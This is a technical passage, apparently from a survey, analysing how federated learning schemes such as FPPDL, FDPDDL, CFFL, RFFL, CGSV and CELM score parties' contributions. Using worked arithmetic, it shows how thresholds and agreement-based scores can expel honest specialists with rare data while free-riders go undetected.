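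The defence is stronger for the specialist with no matches, but only if the other parties will never need its two digits. *Maverick-Aware Shapley Valuation for Client Selection in Federated Learning* (2024) defines a Maverick as a party that alone holds one or more classes. *Is Shapley Value fair?* (2021) gives the example of clinics that each specialise in a different disease. A joint model can learn to recognise a rare disease only if the clinic that treats it takes part. The 2021 paper also proves that Mavericks get low contribution scores early in training, so the problem also arises outside mutual labelling. One remedy is to value parties class by class, as *Class-wise Contribution Estimation via Logit Maximization for Federated Learning* (2026) does.

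Lyu and colleagues tested FDPDDL against a simulated attacker that tries to reconstruct other parties' data during joint training. Their experiment also comes close to testing the specialist. The victims had the digits 0 to 4 and the attacker had 5 to 9. The group usually expelled the attacker in the first stage, which Lyu and colleagues count as a successful defence. But at that point the attacker had only labelled images of digits it had never seen. An honest party with the digits 5 to 9 would have returned the same kind of labels, so the group would presumably have expelled it too.

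### What agreement with a majority shows

Agreement with the majority is useful evidence when the parties are competent and make different mistakes. If three models each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 90% of the time, so a party that often disagrees with it probably has a poor model. Voting adds little when the models are weak. On the hospital data, the best standalone model in the FDPDDL experiments was right only about 54% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The majority of three such models, again with independent errors, would be right about 56% of the time. A party's model can often match that majority and still be almost useless for predicting which patients will return.

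In *Federated Inference*, Seo, Catak and colleagues (2026) tested almost the same score in a related setting, where parties keep their finished models and combine only the predictions. One of their reward rules gave each party a share proportional to how often it agreed with the joint prediction. They compared this with the party's share of the models' total test accuracy. When all parties had a similar mix of classes, the agreement-based shares were close to the accuracy-based ones, but so were equal shares. When the classes were very unevenly spread, the agreement-based shares were often far from the accuracy-based ones and did not consistently do better than equal shares. Test accuracy, which they used only as a reference point, also undervalues specialists.

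Their results on small photographs in ten classes suggest why. With five parties and very uneven data, the majority vote was right 29.7% of the time on average, while the best single model was right 40.5% of the time, so a party could lower its agreement score by labelling a photograph correctly. With seven parties, the majority vote was right 31.8% of the time and the best model 26.9%, so uneven data do not always make the vote worse. But the parties cannot tell which case they are in without the labelled test data that mutual labelling is supposed to replace.

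Scoring parties on how often they match the majority can also reward them for giving answers they believe are wrong. A specialist that recognises a rare digit, but expects the others to call it a 3, scores higher by calling it a 3 too. Peer prediction methods score reports without knowing the right answers, and are designed so that honesty is a party's best strategy when the others are honest. *Incentives for Federated Learning* (2020) applies one of these methods, correlated agreement, which rewards only agreement beyond what chance would produce. In the example, chance accounts for about 6 of the 60 matches. Subtracting them leaves the guesser with nothing, the first specialist with 6, and parties 2 and 3 with 48 and 42. The specialist now scores clearly above the guesser, but its score of 0.06 would still be far below FPPDL's threshold.

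Correlated agreement can also give credit for labels that differ consistently from the majority's. If a party that has never seen a 4 calls every 4 a 9, its labels are still informative because they separate the 4s from most other digits. Lyu and colleagues thought rewards based on agreement would be hard to apply to updates, because such methods need many separate tasks to compare. *Data-Free Evaluation of User Contributions in Federated Learning* (2021) meets this need by treating every model parameter as a task. A party still scores well only if its data help predict other parties' data, which puts a Maverick at a disadvantage. Agreement is also still used to measure trust. *Robust Reputation-Driven Crowdsourced Federated Learning* (2026) bases a party's reputation on how well its updates agree with the consensus, not on how well its model performs.

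Even a perfect score doesn't prove that a party has data. The FDPDDL paper acknowledges that a free-rider could label the samples by hand, but considers this very expensive for complex tasks. Labelling 60 images of digits would take a few minutes, whereas labelling medical scans would require a specialist doctor. The FPPDL paper points out that a party can also label honestly and then send harmful updates, and it regards its scheme as suitable mainly for businesses that are legally liable for what they do. If most of the parties collude, they can give each other high scores and expel anyone they like.

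### Where to set the threshold

Lyu and colleagues tested several thresholds for FPPDL with four honest parties. The parties differed either in their sharing levels or in how much data they had, from 150 to 980 images each. In one version, a malicious fifth party joined them. The results depended on how the threshold compared with an equal share, $1/(|C|-1)$:

| Threshold | Result |
|---|---|
| Less than a third of an equal share | The malicious party could stay in, and fairness fell |
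| Between a third and two thirds | Fairness and accuracy stayed relatively high |
| An equal share | The collaboration ended within five rounds of joint training |
| Twice an equal share | The collaboration ended before joint training began |

Arithmetic explains the last two results. As long as the scores on a list differ, at least one party is below the average. Once the group expels that party, another is below the new average, and so on until only one party is left. With a threshold of twice an equal share, at most one party on a list of three can pass.

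The experiment supports a threshold between a third and two thirds of an equal share when honest parties have similar data. Those parties all drew their images at random from the same collection, so none was a specialist. Lyu and colleagues left non-identically distributed data to future work. In the example, a party that answers perfectly on the digits it has data for would need to have five of the ten to pass FPPDL's threshold of 0.22. Lowering the threshold to 0.11, a third of an equal share, would still exclude the specialist, which scores 0.105.

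Later schemes used lower thresholds. In CFFL, a 2020 scheme in which a central server keeps the scores, Lyu and colleagues set the threshold at a third of an equal share when parties had different amounts of data, and a sixth when they had different numbers of classes. CFFL scores parties by testing their updates, so its thresholds are not directly comparable with the earlier ones. In the labelling example, a sixth of an equal share is 0.056. The specialist with 12 matches would stay in, but so would the guesser, whose score is exactly at the threshold. A threshold of a quarter of an equal share would keep the specialist and exclude the guesser. No threshold could separate the guesser from an honest party whose data covers only one digit, because a model that gives every image the same label also matches about 6 of 60.

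Expulsion matters more than the first scores, which soon lose their influence. FPPDL repeats the labelling in every round and gives the latest result a weight of 80%, so after three rounds the initial score counts for less than 1%. But an expelled party gets no chance to improve. Xu and Lyu, whose scheme uses a threshold of a third of an equal share, state that a party the server has removed cannot return. In one set of their experiments, five honest parties trained with 2, 5 or 10 attackers who mislabelled one digit. In almost every case, the server removed the honest parties and kept the attackers.

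The group could postpone expulsion for a few rounds. An honest specialist would then receive updates from the others, learn the missing digits and match more labels. But a free-rider would receive the same updates and could also match more labels by using the resulting model to label the samples. The first round of labelling is the only one in which a party's answers depend on its own data alone. A group that waits therefore needs to test the updates that parties send as well as their labels.

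### Simpler ways to start

Mutual labelling requires every party to train a generator, and each of the simpler alternatives avoids this.

**Declared data.** The parties can report how much data they have, as they do for federated averaging. CFFL also uses the declared number of examples or classes to decide how much of the aggregate update each party receives, so a party can get more by exaggerating. According to *Incentivizing Truthfulness and Collaborative Fairness in Bayesian Learning*, a common limitation of work on collaborative fairness is that it assumes parties are truthful without checking that they are or giving them a reason to be. *OpenCLAW-Nexus* (2026) multiplies the number of examples by the party's reputation, which helps only if the reputation falls far enough. If one party has 300 examples and a reputation of 0.9, and another claims 3,000 and has a reputation of 0.3, the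 second still gets 77% of the weight. FPPDL instead gives parties a reason to report too little data. A party that releases 60 samples and reports 120 records instead of 600 raises its sharing level from 0.1 to 0.5.

**Local pre-training.** Each party can train alone for a while before the joint rounds begin. This does not produce a score, but it gives parties with better data a head start. FPPDL and FDPDDL use ten passes through the local data, and the FPPDL paper reports that this improved fairness but contributed to slower, less steady training. Lyu and colleagues also recommend pre-training for CFFL, where they used five passes and found slightly higher fairness "in most cases". But in their results, fairness was higher in only 5 of 12 comparisons and almost unchanged on average. The clearest gains, of 3 to 4 points on a scale of 100, came with 20 parties and census data.

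Some methods give every party the same starting score. *Fed-Credit* (2024) starts each party with a credibility of 1. *Fast, Private, and Protected* (2025) also starts each party at 1, then lowers the reputation of everyone who took part in a round that made the model worse. An honest party can therefore lose reputation because it trained alongside an attacker, but it regains that reputation in later, successful rounds.

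*Gradient-Driven Rewards to Guarantee Fairness in Collaborative Machine Learning* (Xu, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) starts every party with a score of zero. The paper's formulas don't work with this start as written, because the server weights the first updates by these scores and the aggregate update would be zero. An implementation needs other weights for the first round, such as equal ones.

Parties are treated alike whether they all start at zero or all start with the same positive score, but the choice affects how much the first round counts. Suppose two parties get first-round results of 0.3 and 0.1. If they start at zero and the server rescales their scores to add up to 1, they have 0.75 and 0.25 after one round. If they start at 0.5 each and the old score keeps a weight of 95%, as in Xu and Lyu's scheme, they have about 0.505 and 0.495. Starting at zero lets scores respond quickly but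 gives full weight to one noisy measurement. Equal positive scores with a heavy weight on the old score protect an honest party from one bad result, but they also let a free-rider keep almost its full share for many rounds.

When the server also uses scores to choose who trains, a party that starts at zero may never get a chance to raise its score. *VARS-FL* (2026) therefore chooses parties at random in the first rounds and later reserves some places in each round for randomly chosen parties.

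Equal positive scores are probably the safest starting point for a few companies that know each other. They let a free-rider receive some updates it hasn't earned, but mutual labelling can exclude an honest specialist before it has sent any updates.

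## Updating scores by testing accuracy

The first scores reflect only what each party's standalone model can do. Once joint training begins, the parties also send updates, and a test can show whether an update makes a model more accurate. Two of the founding schemes use such tests, run by each party on the updates it receives in FDPDDL and by a central server in CFFL. FPPDL continues to test labels instead.

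### Labelling again in every round

In FPPDL, Lyu and colleagues repeat the mutual labelling in every round, with newly drawn synthetic samples and with each party's latest model in place of its standalone one. Party $i$ then combines party $j$'s new share of matches, $m_j/u_i$, with the old score:

$$c_i^j \leftarrow 0.2\,c_i^j + 0.8\,\frac{m_j}{u_i}.$$

The rescaling and the threshold stay the same.

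This rule does not involve examining the updates themselves. FPPDL encrypts them so that the recipient can decrypt only their sum and cannot test one party's update separately.

As training goes on, the labels also depend less on each party's own data. Suppose three parties match 90%, 80% and 60% of the labels at first, and 96%, 95% and 93% after some rounds of joint training. If the scores are based on the latest labels alone, they go from 0.391, 0.348 and 0.261 to 0.338, 0.335 and 0.327, becoming almost equal although no party's data have changed.

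### Removing one party's update

FDPDDL protects updates with added noise instead of hiding them from the recipient, so the recipient can test each one. Lyu and colleagues have every party set aside 20% of its own data as a validation set. In each round, party $i$ does the following:

1. It adds its own update and the updates it has received to its parameters, and measures the accuracy $a$ on its validation set.
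2. It subtracts party $j$'s update and measures the accuracy again, which gives $a_{-j}$.
3. It computes the ratio $x = a/(a + a_{-j})$, which is 0.5 if the removal made no difference and higher if accuracy fell.
4. It turns the ratio into a new score with a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1:

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-15(x-0.5)}}.$$

5. It averages the new score with the old one and rescales the list to add up to 1.

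Suppose party 1 reaches 90% accuracy with everyone's updates. Removing party 2's update costs 2 points, removing party 3's changes nothing, and removing party 4's gains 2 points. Before averaging with the old scores, the results are:

| Update removed | Accuracy without it | $x$ | $f(x)$ | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party 2 | 88% | 0.506 | 0.521 | 0.347 |
| Party 3 | 90% | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.333 |
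| Party 4 | 92% | 0.495 | 0.479 | 0.320 |

Party 2's score is only about 9% higher than party 4's, even though party 2 helped and party 4 did harm. The factor of 15 makes the sigmoid steep, but realistic changes in accuracy barely move $x$ from 0.5. With four parties, FDPDDL's threshold is 0.167. If the other two parties' updates made no difference, party 4 would stay below the threshold only if removing its update kept raising accuracy by about 45%, for example from 60% to 87%.

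A free-rider that sends only zeros gets 0.5, the same as party 3. Under this formula, updates lower a party's credibility only if they harm the model, although Lyu and colleagues expect meaningless updates to lower it too.

The test also covers only a single round, because subtracting a party's latest update leaves all its earlier ones in the model. A party that contributed a lot in the first ten rounds but now has nothing new to add gets the same 0.5 as one that never contributed. A true leave-one-out value would compare the joint model with one trained without the party from the start.

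### How much 120 examples can show

In the experiments with handwritten digits, most parties had 600 images, so they validated on 120. One image is then worth 0.83 percentage points. At 90% accuracy, the standard error, or typical size of the chance error in the measurement, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{120}} \approx 0.027,$$

or 2.7 points. This is larger than the 2-point effects in the example.

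The comparison is more precise than this suggests, because party 1 tests both versions of the model on the same 120 images. A smudged 7 that both versions misread lowers both accuracies equally, so the difference depends only on images that one version gets right and the other gets wrong. Suppose there are four such images, and the version with party 2's update gets three of them right while the other version gets one. The difference in accuracy is 2/120, or 1.7 points, and its standard error is about $\sqrt{3+1}/120$, also 1.7 points. With two separate sets of 120 images, the standard error would be 3.9 points. The paired difference has a smaller standard error than a single accuracy measurement as long as the two versions differ in correctness on fewer than about 11 images.

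Even so, a difference no larger than its standard error could easily be due to chance. For the difference to be twice its standard error, party 1 would need about 480 validation images, or most of its data. The experiment with hospital records had even less validation data, with each party using 80 of its 400 records. At the best standalone model's accuracy of 54%, the standard error of one measurement was about 5.6 points. Models this close to guessing probably disagree on many records, which would make pairing less helpful.

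### Testing updates on a server

A central server can test every party on the same validation set, and a larger one. In CFFL, Lyu and colleagues have the server measure an accuracy $v_j$ for each party and compute

$$c_j = \sinh\!\left(5\,\frac{v_j}{\sum_k v_k}\right), \qquad \sinh(z) = \frac{e^{z}-e^{-z}}{2}.$$

The server then averages this value with the old reputation and rescales all the reputations to add up to 1. The hyperbolic sine grows faster than its argument. Lyu and colleagues call the 5 a punishment factor because it is meant to widen the gap between informative and uninformative parties.

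The meaning of $v_j$ depends on how much the parties upload. If they send complete updates, the server keeps a copy of each party's model, adds only that party's updates to it and tests the result, which is close to testing the party's standalone accuracy. If they send only the largest 10% of the values, the server adds each party's values to one shared auxiliary model and tests the result.

Suppose five parties send complete updates. Four are honest, and the fifth sends random numbers, so its copy recognises digits no better than guessing:

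| Party | Accuracy | Share of total accuracy | Score after sinh |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 92% | 0.252 | 0.258 |
| Second | 90% | 0.247 | 0.249 |
| Third | 88% | 0.241 | 0.241 |
| Fourth | 85% | 0.233 | 0.230 |
| Random numbers | 10% | 0.027 | 0.022 |

The rule clearly identifies the random party but hardly separates the honest ones. The first party's score is only 12% higher than the fourth's, although the fourth party's model makes almost twice as many errors.

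The sinh function has little effect because $\sinh(z)$ is almost equal to $z$ when $z$ is small. With five parties, the honest parties' arguments are around 1.2. With 20 equally good parties they would be 0.25, and $\sinh(0.25)$ is 0.253, so the punishment almost disappears. A factor that increased with the number of parties would avoid this.

The formula also uses accuracy itself, not the change in accuracy. This matters most when parties send only part of their updates, because every test then starts from the same auxiliary model. If that model has 90% accuracy, a party that sends zeros scores 90%. An honest party with only a few digits to train on may lower the accuracy to 85% and rank below the party that sent zeros. Lyu and colleagues tested a free-rider that always sent random values, and the server always isolated it early.

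More recently, *Class-wise Contribution Estimation via Logit Maximization for Federated Learning* compared CFFL with a competing method, CELM, using free-riders that were harder to spot. The free-rider had few classes, all of them well represented among the other parties. The paper measures detection by the probability that a free-rider scores lower than an honest party, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. CFFL achieved 0.52 on photographs of clothing and 0.76 on small colour photographs. When the group also included a party with rare classes, CFFL achieved 0.67 on both. CELM achieved 1.00 in all four cases. These results fit the arithmetic above, in which CFFL detects a party that sends noise but barely separates parties whose models all work.

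### What averaging over rounds removes

Any single round's result depends partly on chance, such as the order of the training examples or the noise added for privacy. This is why the schemes average new scores with old ones. If $a$ is the weight of the new measurement $m_t$, the score after round $t$ is

$$s_t = (1-a)\,s_{t-1} + a\,m_t .$$

If the errors in different rounds are independent, the random error eventually shrinks to $\sqrt{a/(2-a)}$ of its single-round size. A weight of 0.8 leaves 82% of it, a weight of 0.5 leaves 58%, and Xu and Lyu's weight of 0.05 leaves 16%. But heavier smoothing makes the score respond more slowly. With a weight of 0.05, the starting score still makes up about 10% of the current score after 45 rounds, and CFFL's experiments lasted only 30 or 50 rounds.

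The founding schemes give old scores less weight than stated, and so smooth less, because their formulas, as printed, combine old scores that add up to 1 with new scores that do not. In FDPDDL with four parties, the three new scores on a list are each close to 0.5 and add up to about 1.5. After rescaling, the old scores have a weight of 1/(1 + 1.5), or 40%. With 50 parties, the 49 new scores add up to about 24.5, and the old scores have a weight of about 4%.

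| Scheme | Stated weight of the new score | Weight in the printed formulas |
|---|---|---|
| FPPDL, 4 parties that match 90% of labels | 80% | 92% |
| FDPDDL, 4 parties | 50% | 60% |
| FDPDDL, 50 parties | 50% | 96% |
| CFFL, the five parties above | 50% | 86% |

An implementation would match the stated weights if it rescaled the new scores first. The choice affects how quickly the server expels a party. If all five parties in the CFFL example start at 0.2, the printed formula puts the random party at 0.046 after one round, below the threshold of 0.067. Rescaling first would put it at 0.111 after one round and just below the threshold after two.

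Averaging does not remove bias, an error that goes in the same direction every time. Suppose a children's hospital sends updates that raise accuracy on children's records by 10 points and lower it on adults' records by 1. If 5% of the validation records are children's, the measured effect is 0.05 × 10 − 0.95 × 1, or −0.45 points, and averaging over 100 rounds still gives −0.45. If half the records are children's, the measured effect is +4.5 points.

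Reusing the same validation set also repeats any chance sampling error in every round, which biases the scores. If party 1's 120 images happen to include too many smudged 7s, they affect every round, so the rounds' errors are no longer independent. FPPDL partly avoids this by drawing new samples each time from a pool of 1,000 synthetic images. But if the generator's training data didn't include a particular digit, all 1,000 images will lack it.

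*FedRandom* (Geimer, Fiz Pontiveros and State, 2026) reduced the variation in contribution scores between runs much more than their distance from a baseline. The method runs the whole training 30 times, choosing at random in every round how the server combines the updates, and averages the resulting scores. Compared with eight runs that each used one fixed way of combining updates, the scores varied at least four times less from run to run. The distance between the average scores and the baseline fell by at most 37% in the 36 reported settings, and rose in three of them. In one setting with small photographs, the spread fell from 0.057 to 0.005, while the distance fell only from 0.349 to 0.342. The baseline was each party's share of the data, which is a questionable measure of contribution, so part of the remaining distance may not be error.

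More elaborate smoothing has the same limit. *Data-Free Contribution Estimation in Federated Learning using Gradient von Neumann Entropy* (Ukaye, Abdu-Aguye and colleagues, 2026) combines two measurements with a Kalman filter, which weights each one by how reliable it seems. The filter gives a measurement less weight when its ranking of the parties differs from the ranking the filter predicted. If one measurement's ranking has a correlation of 0.9 with the prediction and the other's has 0.5, the first gets about five times the weight. This reduces the influence of measurements that fluctuate between rounds, but a measurement that undervalues the same party in every round still looks reliable.

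### Whose data are in the validation set

In FDPDDL, each party scores updates on its own validation set, which resembles the rest of its data. The score therefore measures how useful an update is for the cases the party already sees. If party 1 has no images of 8s and 9s, its validation set has none either. An update from a party that specialises in those digits cannot raise party 1's measured accuracy, and is more likely to lower it than leave it unchanged. Each party also gives up a fifth of its training data for validation, which is a significant loss when it has only 600 images.

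The server has to get its validation set from another source. If the parties supply it, whoever supplies the most has the greatest influence on the scores. A public dataset avoids this, but may not resemble any party's customers or patients. CFFL's experiments avoided the problem by using a random 10% of the training examples as the validation set. If that means 10% of all 60,000 digit images, the server had 6,000, twice as many as the five parties together. With 6,000 images, the standard error at 90% accuracy is only 0.4 percentage points, but a server with that much data could train a good model by itself.

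The CELM paper reran CFFL with five parties and a validation set that matched the parties' overall mix of data. CFFL did well when parties with more classes also had more examples, reaching 88.1% accuracy on the clothing photographs, compared with 83.1% when all parties' updates had equal weight. It did worse when the classes were split very unevenly at random. In one such case, on the small colour photographs, its accuracy was 55.9%, compared with 65.1% for equal weights, and varied widely between repetitions. Accuracy can therefore be a poor measure of what each party adds even when the validation set matches the parties' overall mix.

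### Recent schemes that still use validation data

Some newer schemes keep the validation set but change what the server measures on it. FedIF, which Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) present in *Lightweight and Robust Federated Data Valuation*, replaces accuracy with the loss. The server computes the gradient of the validation loss, which is the direction in which changing the parameters raises the loss fastest. It then compares this with each party's update:

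$$\Phi_i = \frac{w - w_i}{\lVert w - w_i\rVert}\cdot\nabla \ell(w, V),$$

where $w$ is the joint model, $w_i$ the party's model after local training and $V$ the validation set. The result estimates how much a small step in the direction of party $i$'s update would lower the loss. The loss changes whenever the model becomes more or less confident, so the measurement does not move in steps of one example as accuracy does. It is also cheap, because one gradient serves for all parties. On small colour photographs, combining the updates took 0.18 seconds per round, compared with 92 seconds for a method that estimates Shapley values.

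FedIF then rescales the results so that the best party in each round gets 1 and the worst gets 0. This avoids CFFL's near-equal scores but can exaggerate small differences. The four honest parties in the earlier example would get 1, 0.71, 0.43 and 0. If the random party joined, they would all get between 0.91 and 1. The worst party always gets 0, even when all the parties are equally good and their results differ only by chance, so smoothing matters more than in CFFL. Tang and colleagues give the new score a weight of 0.3 or 0.4, depending on the dataset.

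One experiment tested FedIF with 100 parties, half of which had wrong labels on 50% to 60% of their examples. The joint model reached 59.1% accuracy on the colour photographs, compared with 54.0% for ordinary federated averaging. The server had 2,000 validation images from the same collection as the test images, while the average party had 500 images for training. The experiment therefore shows how FedIF performs with a large, well-matched validation set, which few real groups will have.

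KhademSohi, Hemmati and colleagues (2025), in *Owen Sampling Accelerates Contribution Estimation in Federated Learning*, keep a small validation set on the server and reduce the number of models the server has to test. They warn that a single dataset can misrepresent a party's usefulness. Choosing parties by score makes this worse, so their server sometimes chooses parties at random, as the one in VARS-FL does, and at other times gives a bonus to parties it has rarely chosen. This gives a party with rare data more chances to show that its data is useful, but they help only if the validation set includes its classes; otherwise, the party will just get more low scores.

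CELM measures contributions without validation data. For each party's model and each class, the server starts with random noise and adjusts it until the model responds as strongly as possible to that class. A model trained on many examples of a class usually responds more strongly. The server subtracts the joint model's average response, calculates each party's share of the remaining evidence for each class, and averages those shares over all classes.

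Suppose there are five parties and ten classes. A party whose only class is held by nobody else gets all the evidence for that class and, ideally, a score of 0.10. If all five parties hold that class equally, the party gets a fifth of the evidence and a score of 0.02. In an experiment with rare classes on the colour photographs, weighting updates by CELM's scores gave 61% accuracy on those classes, compared with 45% for CFFL and 40% for equal weights. One weakness is that an overconfident model can appear to have seen more examples than it has.

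CELM still smooths its scores, giving each new measurement a weight of 0.5, but it measures only during the first 5% of rounds. By then the joint model has begun to learn every class, and the parties' models become hard to tell apart, as they do in FPPDL's repeated labelling. The scores then stay fixed, so a party could stop contributing without lowering its score.

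## Updating scores by comparing the direction of updates

A server without a validation set can still compare the parties' updates with one another. An update holds one number for each parameter, so it has a direction and a length. Parties whose data train the model to do similar things send updates that point in similar directions. Two of the founding schemes, RFFL (by Xu and Lyu) and the cosine gradient Shapley value (CGSV, by Xu and colleagues), use this similarity to score the parties.

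Both measure agreement by the cosine of the angle between two updates:

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}.$$

Here $a\cdot b$ is the sum of the products of matching entries, and $\lVert a\rVert$ is the length of $a$. The cosine is 1 if the updates point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The updates (1, 0) and (5, 0) have a cosine of 1, while (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine of 0.

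### How RFFL keeps reputations

In each round of RFFL, the server does the following:

1. It rescales every update to the same length $\Gamma$ and adds the updates up, weighted by the parties' current reputations $r_i$:

$$u_N=\sum_i r_i\,u_i,\qquad u_i=\Gamma\,\frac{\Delta w_i}{\lVert\Delta w_i\rVert}.$$

2. It computes the cosine between each party's update and this aggregate update.
3. It averages the result with the old reputation, which keeps a weight of 95%:

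$$r_i\leftarrow 0.95\,r_i+0.05\,\cos(u_i,u_N).$$

The reputations add up to 1. The server permanently removes any party whose reputation falls below $1/(3n)$, a third of an equal share.

Rescaling stops a party from gaining influence by multiplying its update by 100. It also discards information, because a party whose examples the model already predicts well sends a short update, and rescaling makes it as long as everyone else's. Direction still seems to be a better guide to contribution than distance. Xu and colleagues compared scores based on cosines with scores based on the distance between updates, in a test where ten parties had different numbers of digit images. The parties' final accuracy averaged about 75% with cosines and 54% with distances.

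### From one cosine to a Shapley value

CGSV applies the same comparison to coalitions. If $u_S$ is the weighted sum of the updates of coalition $S$, the coalition's value is

$$v(S)=\cos(u_S,u_N),$$

and a party's contribution $\phi_i$ is its Shapley value in this game. The full group has a value of 1, because $u_N$ agrees perfectly with itself, so the parties' contributions add up to 1.

Computing $\phi_i$ exactly would mean comparing every coalition's update with the aggregate. Xu and colleagues therefore replace it with a single cosine per party, the one that RFFL uses:

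$$\phi_i\approx\psi_i=\cos(u_i,u_N).$$

This makes scoring very fast. When ten parties trained on handwritten digits, it added about 5 seconds to the total training time. CFFL's accuracy tests added 22 seconds, and a method that estimates Shapley values from validation accuracy added almost 12,000 seconds.

A theorem is meant to justify the shortcut. It assumes that all rescaled updates have length $\Gamma$ and that $|u_i\cdot u_N|\ge 1/I$ for every party, where $I$ is some positive number. The error then satisfies

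$$\phi_i-L_i\psi_i\le I\,\Gamma^2 .$$

The factor $L_i$ disappears when the server rescales the scores, provided it is about the same for every party. The proof that it is relies on the further assumption that the updates in a coalition never nearly cancel out.

The bound guarantees very little. The weights add up to 1, so $u_N$ cannot be longer than $\Gamma$, and $u_i\cdot u_N$ cannot exceed $\Gamma^2$. The theorem's condition then requires $1/I\le\Gamma^2$, so $I\,\Gamma^2$ is always at least 1, and the theorem allows an error as large as the total that all the parties divide between them. A smaller $\Gamma$ does not help, because $I$ has to grow at least as fast as $\Gamma^2$ shrinks.

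The condition fails completely when a party's update is at right angles to the aggregate. Xu and colleagues treat such an update as low quality, but it could equally come from a party whose data are unlike everyone else's.

They also tested the approximation on random vectors. They drew one vector per party from a normal distribution, computed the exact values, and compared the single cosine with an estimate based on sampling the orders in which parties could join. The single cosine was faster and more accurate, and its advantage grew with the number of parties. But random vectors with 1,024 entries are almost at right angles to each other, with a typical cosine of about 0.03 in absolute value. The simulated parties were practically interchangeable and each had an exact value close to $1/n$, so giving every party the same score would also have been accurate. The test shows that the single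 cosine adds little noise when parties are equal, but it doesn't show that the cosine ranks unequal parties correctly.

### How the aggregate confirms itself

Each party's update is compared with an aggregate that itself depends on the scores, so a small initial difference can grow. Suppose a model has two parameters. Parties 1 and 2 have the same kind of data and always send the update (1, 0). Party 3 has a different kind and always sends (0, 1). All three start with equal weights, and for now each round's cosines become the next round's weights, without being averaged with earlier scores.

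In the first round, the aggregate points in the direction (2, 1). Its cosine with (1, 0) is $2/\sqrt5$, or 0.894, and its cosine with (0, 1) is $1/\sqrt5$, or 0.447. Parties 1 and 2 therefore get twice the weight of party 3, which turns the next aggregate further towards them:

| Round | Weights at the start | Cosine for parties 1 and 2 | Cosine for party 3 | New weights | Party 3's new share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
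| 1 | 1 : 1 : 1 | 0.894 | 0.447 | 2 : 2 : 1 | 0.200 |
| 2 | 2 : 2 : 1 | 0.970 | 0.243 | 4 : 4 : 1 | 0.111 |
| 3 | 4 : 4 : 1 | 0.992 | 0.124 | 8 : 8 : 1 | 0.059 |

RFFL's threshold for three parties is 1/9, or 0.111. Party 3 is exactly at the threshold after the second update and below it after the third, so the server removes the only party with the second kind of data. When the majority is larger, the minority party falls below the threshold sooner. With four identical parties and one that differs, the first update gives weights of 4:4:4:4:1, and the differing party's share of 1/17 is already below the threshold of 1/15.

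Computing the exact Shapley value would not prevent this. In the first round, the exact CGSV values are 0.399 for parties 1 and 2 and 0.202 for party 3, almost the same as the rescaled cosines of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. When accuracy defined the value of a coalition, the Shapley value made parties with duplicate data share the credit. Here each duplicate also shifts the reference direction towards its own update, so the two parties with the same data each score about twice as much as the party with unique data. The approximation is accurate here, so the unfairness comes from the definition of value. The theorem's bound is 3 for any value of $\Gamma$.

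### Whether memory prevents the exclusion

With 95% memory, party 3 loses its share much more slowly, at a rate that depends on when the server rescales the scores to add up to 1. If the server adds the raw cosines to the old reputations and then rescales, party 3 falls below the threshold at about the 24th update. If it rescales the cosines first, party 3 does so at about the 50th. Xu and Lyu report that free-riders sending random numbers dropped out within five rounds. This fits the first order better, because with the second, even a party that scored zero every time would need 22 rounds to lose two thirds of an equal share. Their experiments ran for 60 rounds with digits and 200 with small colour photographs, long enough to exclude party 3 with either order.

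Memory delays the final scores but doesn't change them, as long as the updates stay the same. Each round then amounts to multiplying the scores by the table of cosines between the parties' updates. Repeating this multiplication, which is called power iteration, leads to the same scores whether each step is large or small. Those scores depend on how closely the parties' updates agree.

A little agreement is enough to save party 3. Suppose its update is partly in line with the other two, with a cosine of $c$ to each of them. Its long-run share is then:

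| $c$ | Party 3's long-run share | Result under RFFL |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Removed |
| 0.1 | 0.089 | Removed |
| 0.2 | 0.157 | Stays |
| 0.5 | 0.268 | Stays |
| 1 | 0.333 | Stays |

The dividing line is about 0.13. A hospital that treats a rare disease along with many common ones would probably stay in, though with less weight than the others, while one that treats only the rare disease might be dropped.

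Real updates change during training, and this could help party 3. Once the joint model has learned what it can from parties 1 and 2, their updates consist mostly of noise and agree less with each other, while party 3's updates still point the same way. CGSV, unlike RFFL, has no threshold for removal, so a party's score can recover at any time. In an experiment by Xu and colleagues with three parties that had different numbers of classes, the party with the best data scored too low at first, but its score soon rose. However, that party had the most classes, so its recovery is little evidence of what would happen to a party whose only class is rare.

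### When agreement is a fair sign of quality

Agreement with the aggregate is a good measure of contribution when all parties are trying to learn the same thing and differ only in how noisy their data are. Each update is then a common direction plus its own error. The errors largely cancel in the aggregate, so it is closer to the common direction than most single updates are.

Suppose the common part of an update has length 1 and the error, at right angles to it, has length $\sigma$. The cosine between the update and the common direction is then $1/\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}$. This is 0.89 for an error of 0.5, 0.71 for an error of 1 and 0.45 for an error of 2, so noisier parties score lower, as they should. In an experiment by Xu and colleagues, scores also fell steadily as the share of wrong labels rose.

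Party 3 also got a cosine of 0.45 in the first round of the example, so the server cannot tell a party with rare data from one whose update is mostly noise. A free-rider that sends random numbers looks the same, because its update is almost at right angles to the honest ones. Unlike party 3's updates, the free-rider's point in a new direction every round, but neither RFFL nor CGSV checks for this.

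The original experiments did not test rare data, because whenever the number of classes varied between parties, one party had all ten. Scoring parties by how closely their update directions agree works well under those conditions. Xu and Lyu report that with ten parties, the average party's accuracy on handwritten digits rose from 53% when training alone to 73% with RFFL.

*Class-wise Contribution Estimation via Logit Maximization for Federated Learning*, the paper that introduced CELM, tested CGSV on groups that included a Maverick. With CGSV, the joint model's accuracy on the rare classes was 0% for both photographs of clothing and small colour photographs, compared with 82% and 40% respectively with equal weights. CGSV also misjudged free-riders more often when a Maverick was present. Without a Maverick, a free-rider with few and common classes scored below an honest party at least 96%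 of the time. With a Maverick, this fell to 79% for the clothing photographs and 8% for the colour photographs. This is the result expected from the example, since a free-rider with common classes agrees with the majority and a Maverick does not.

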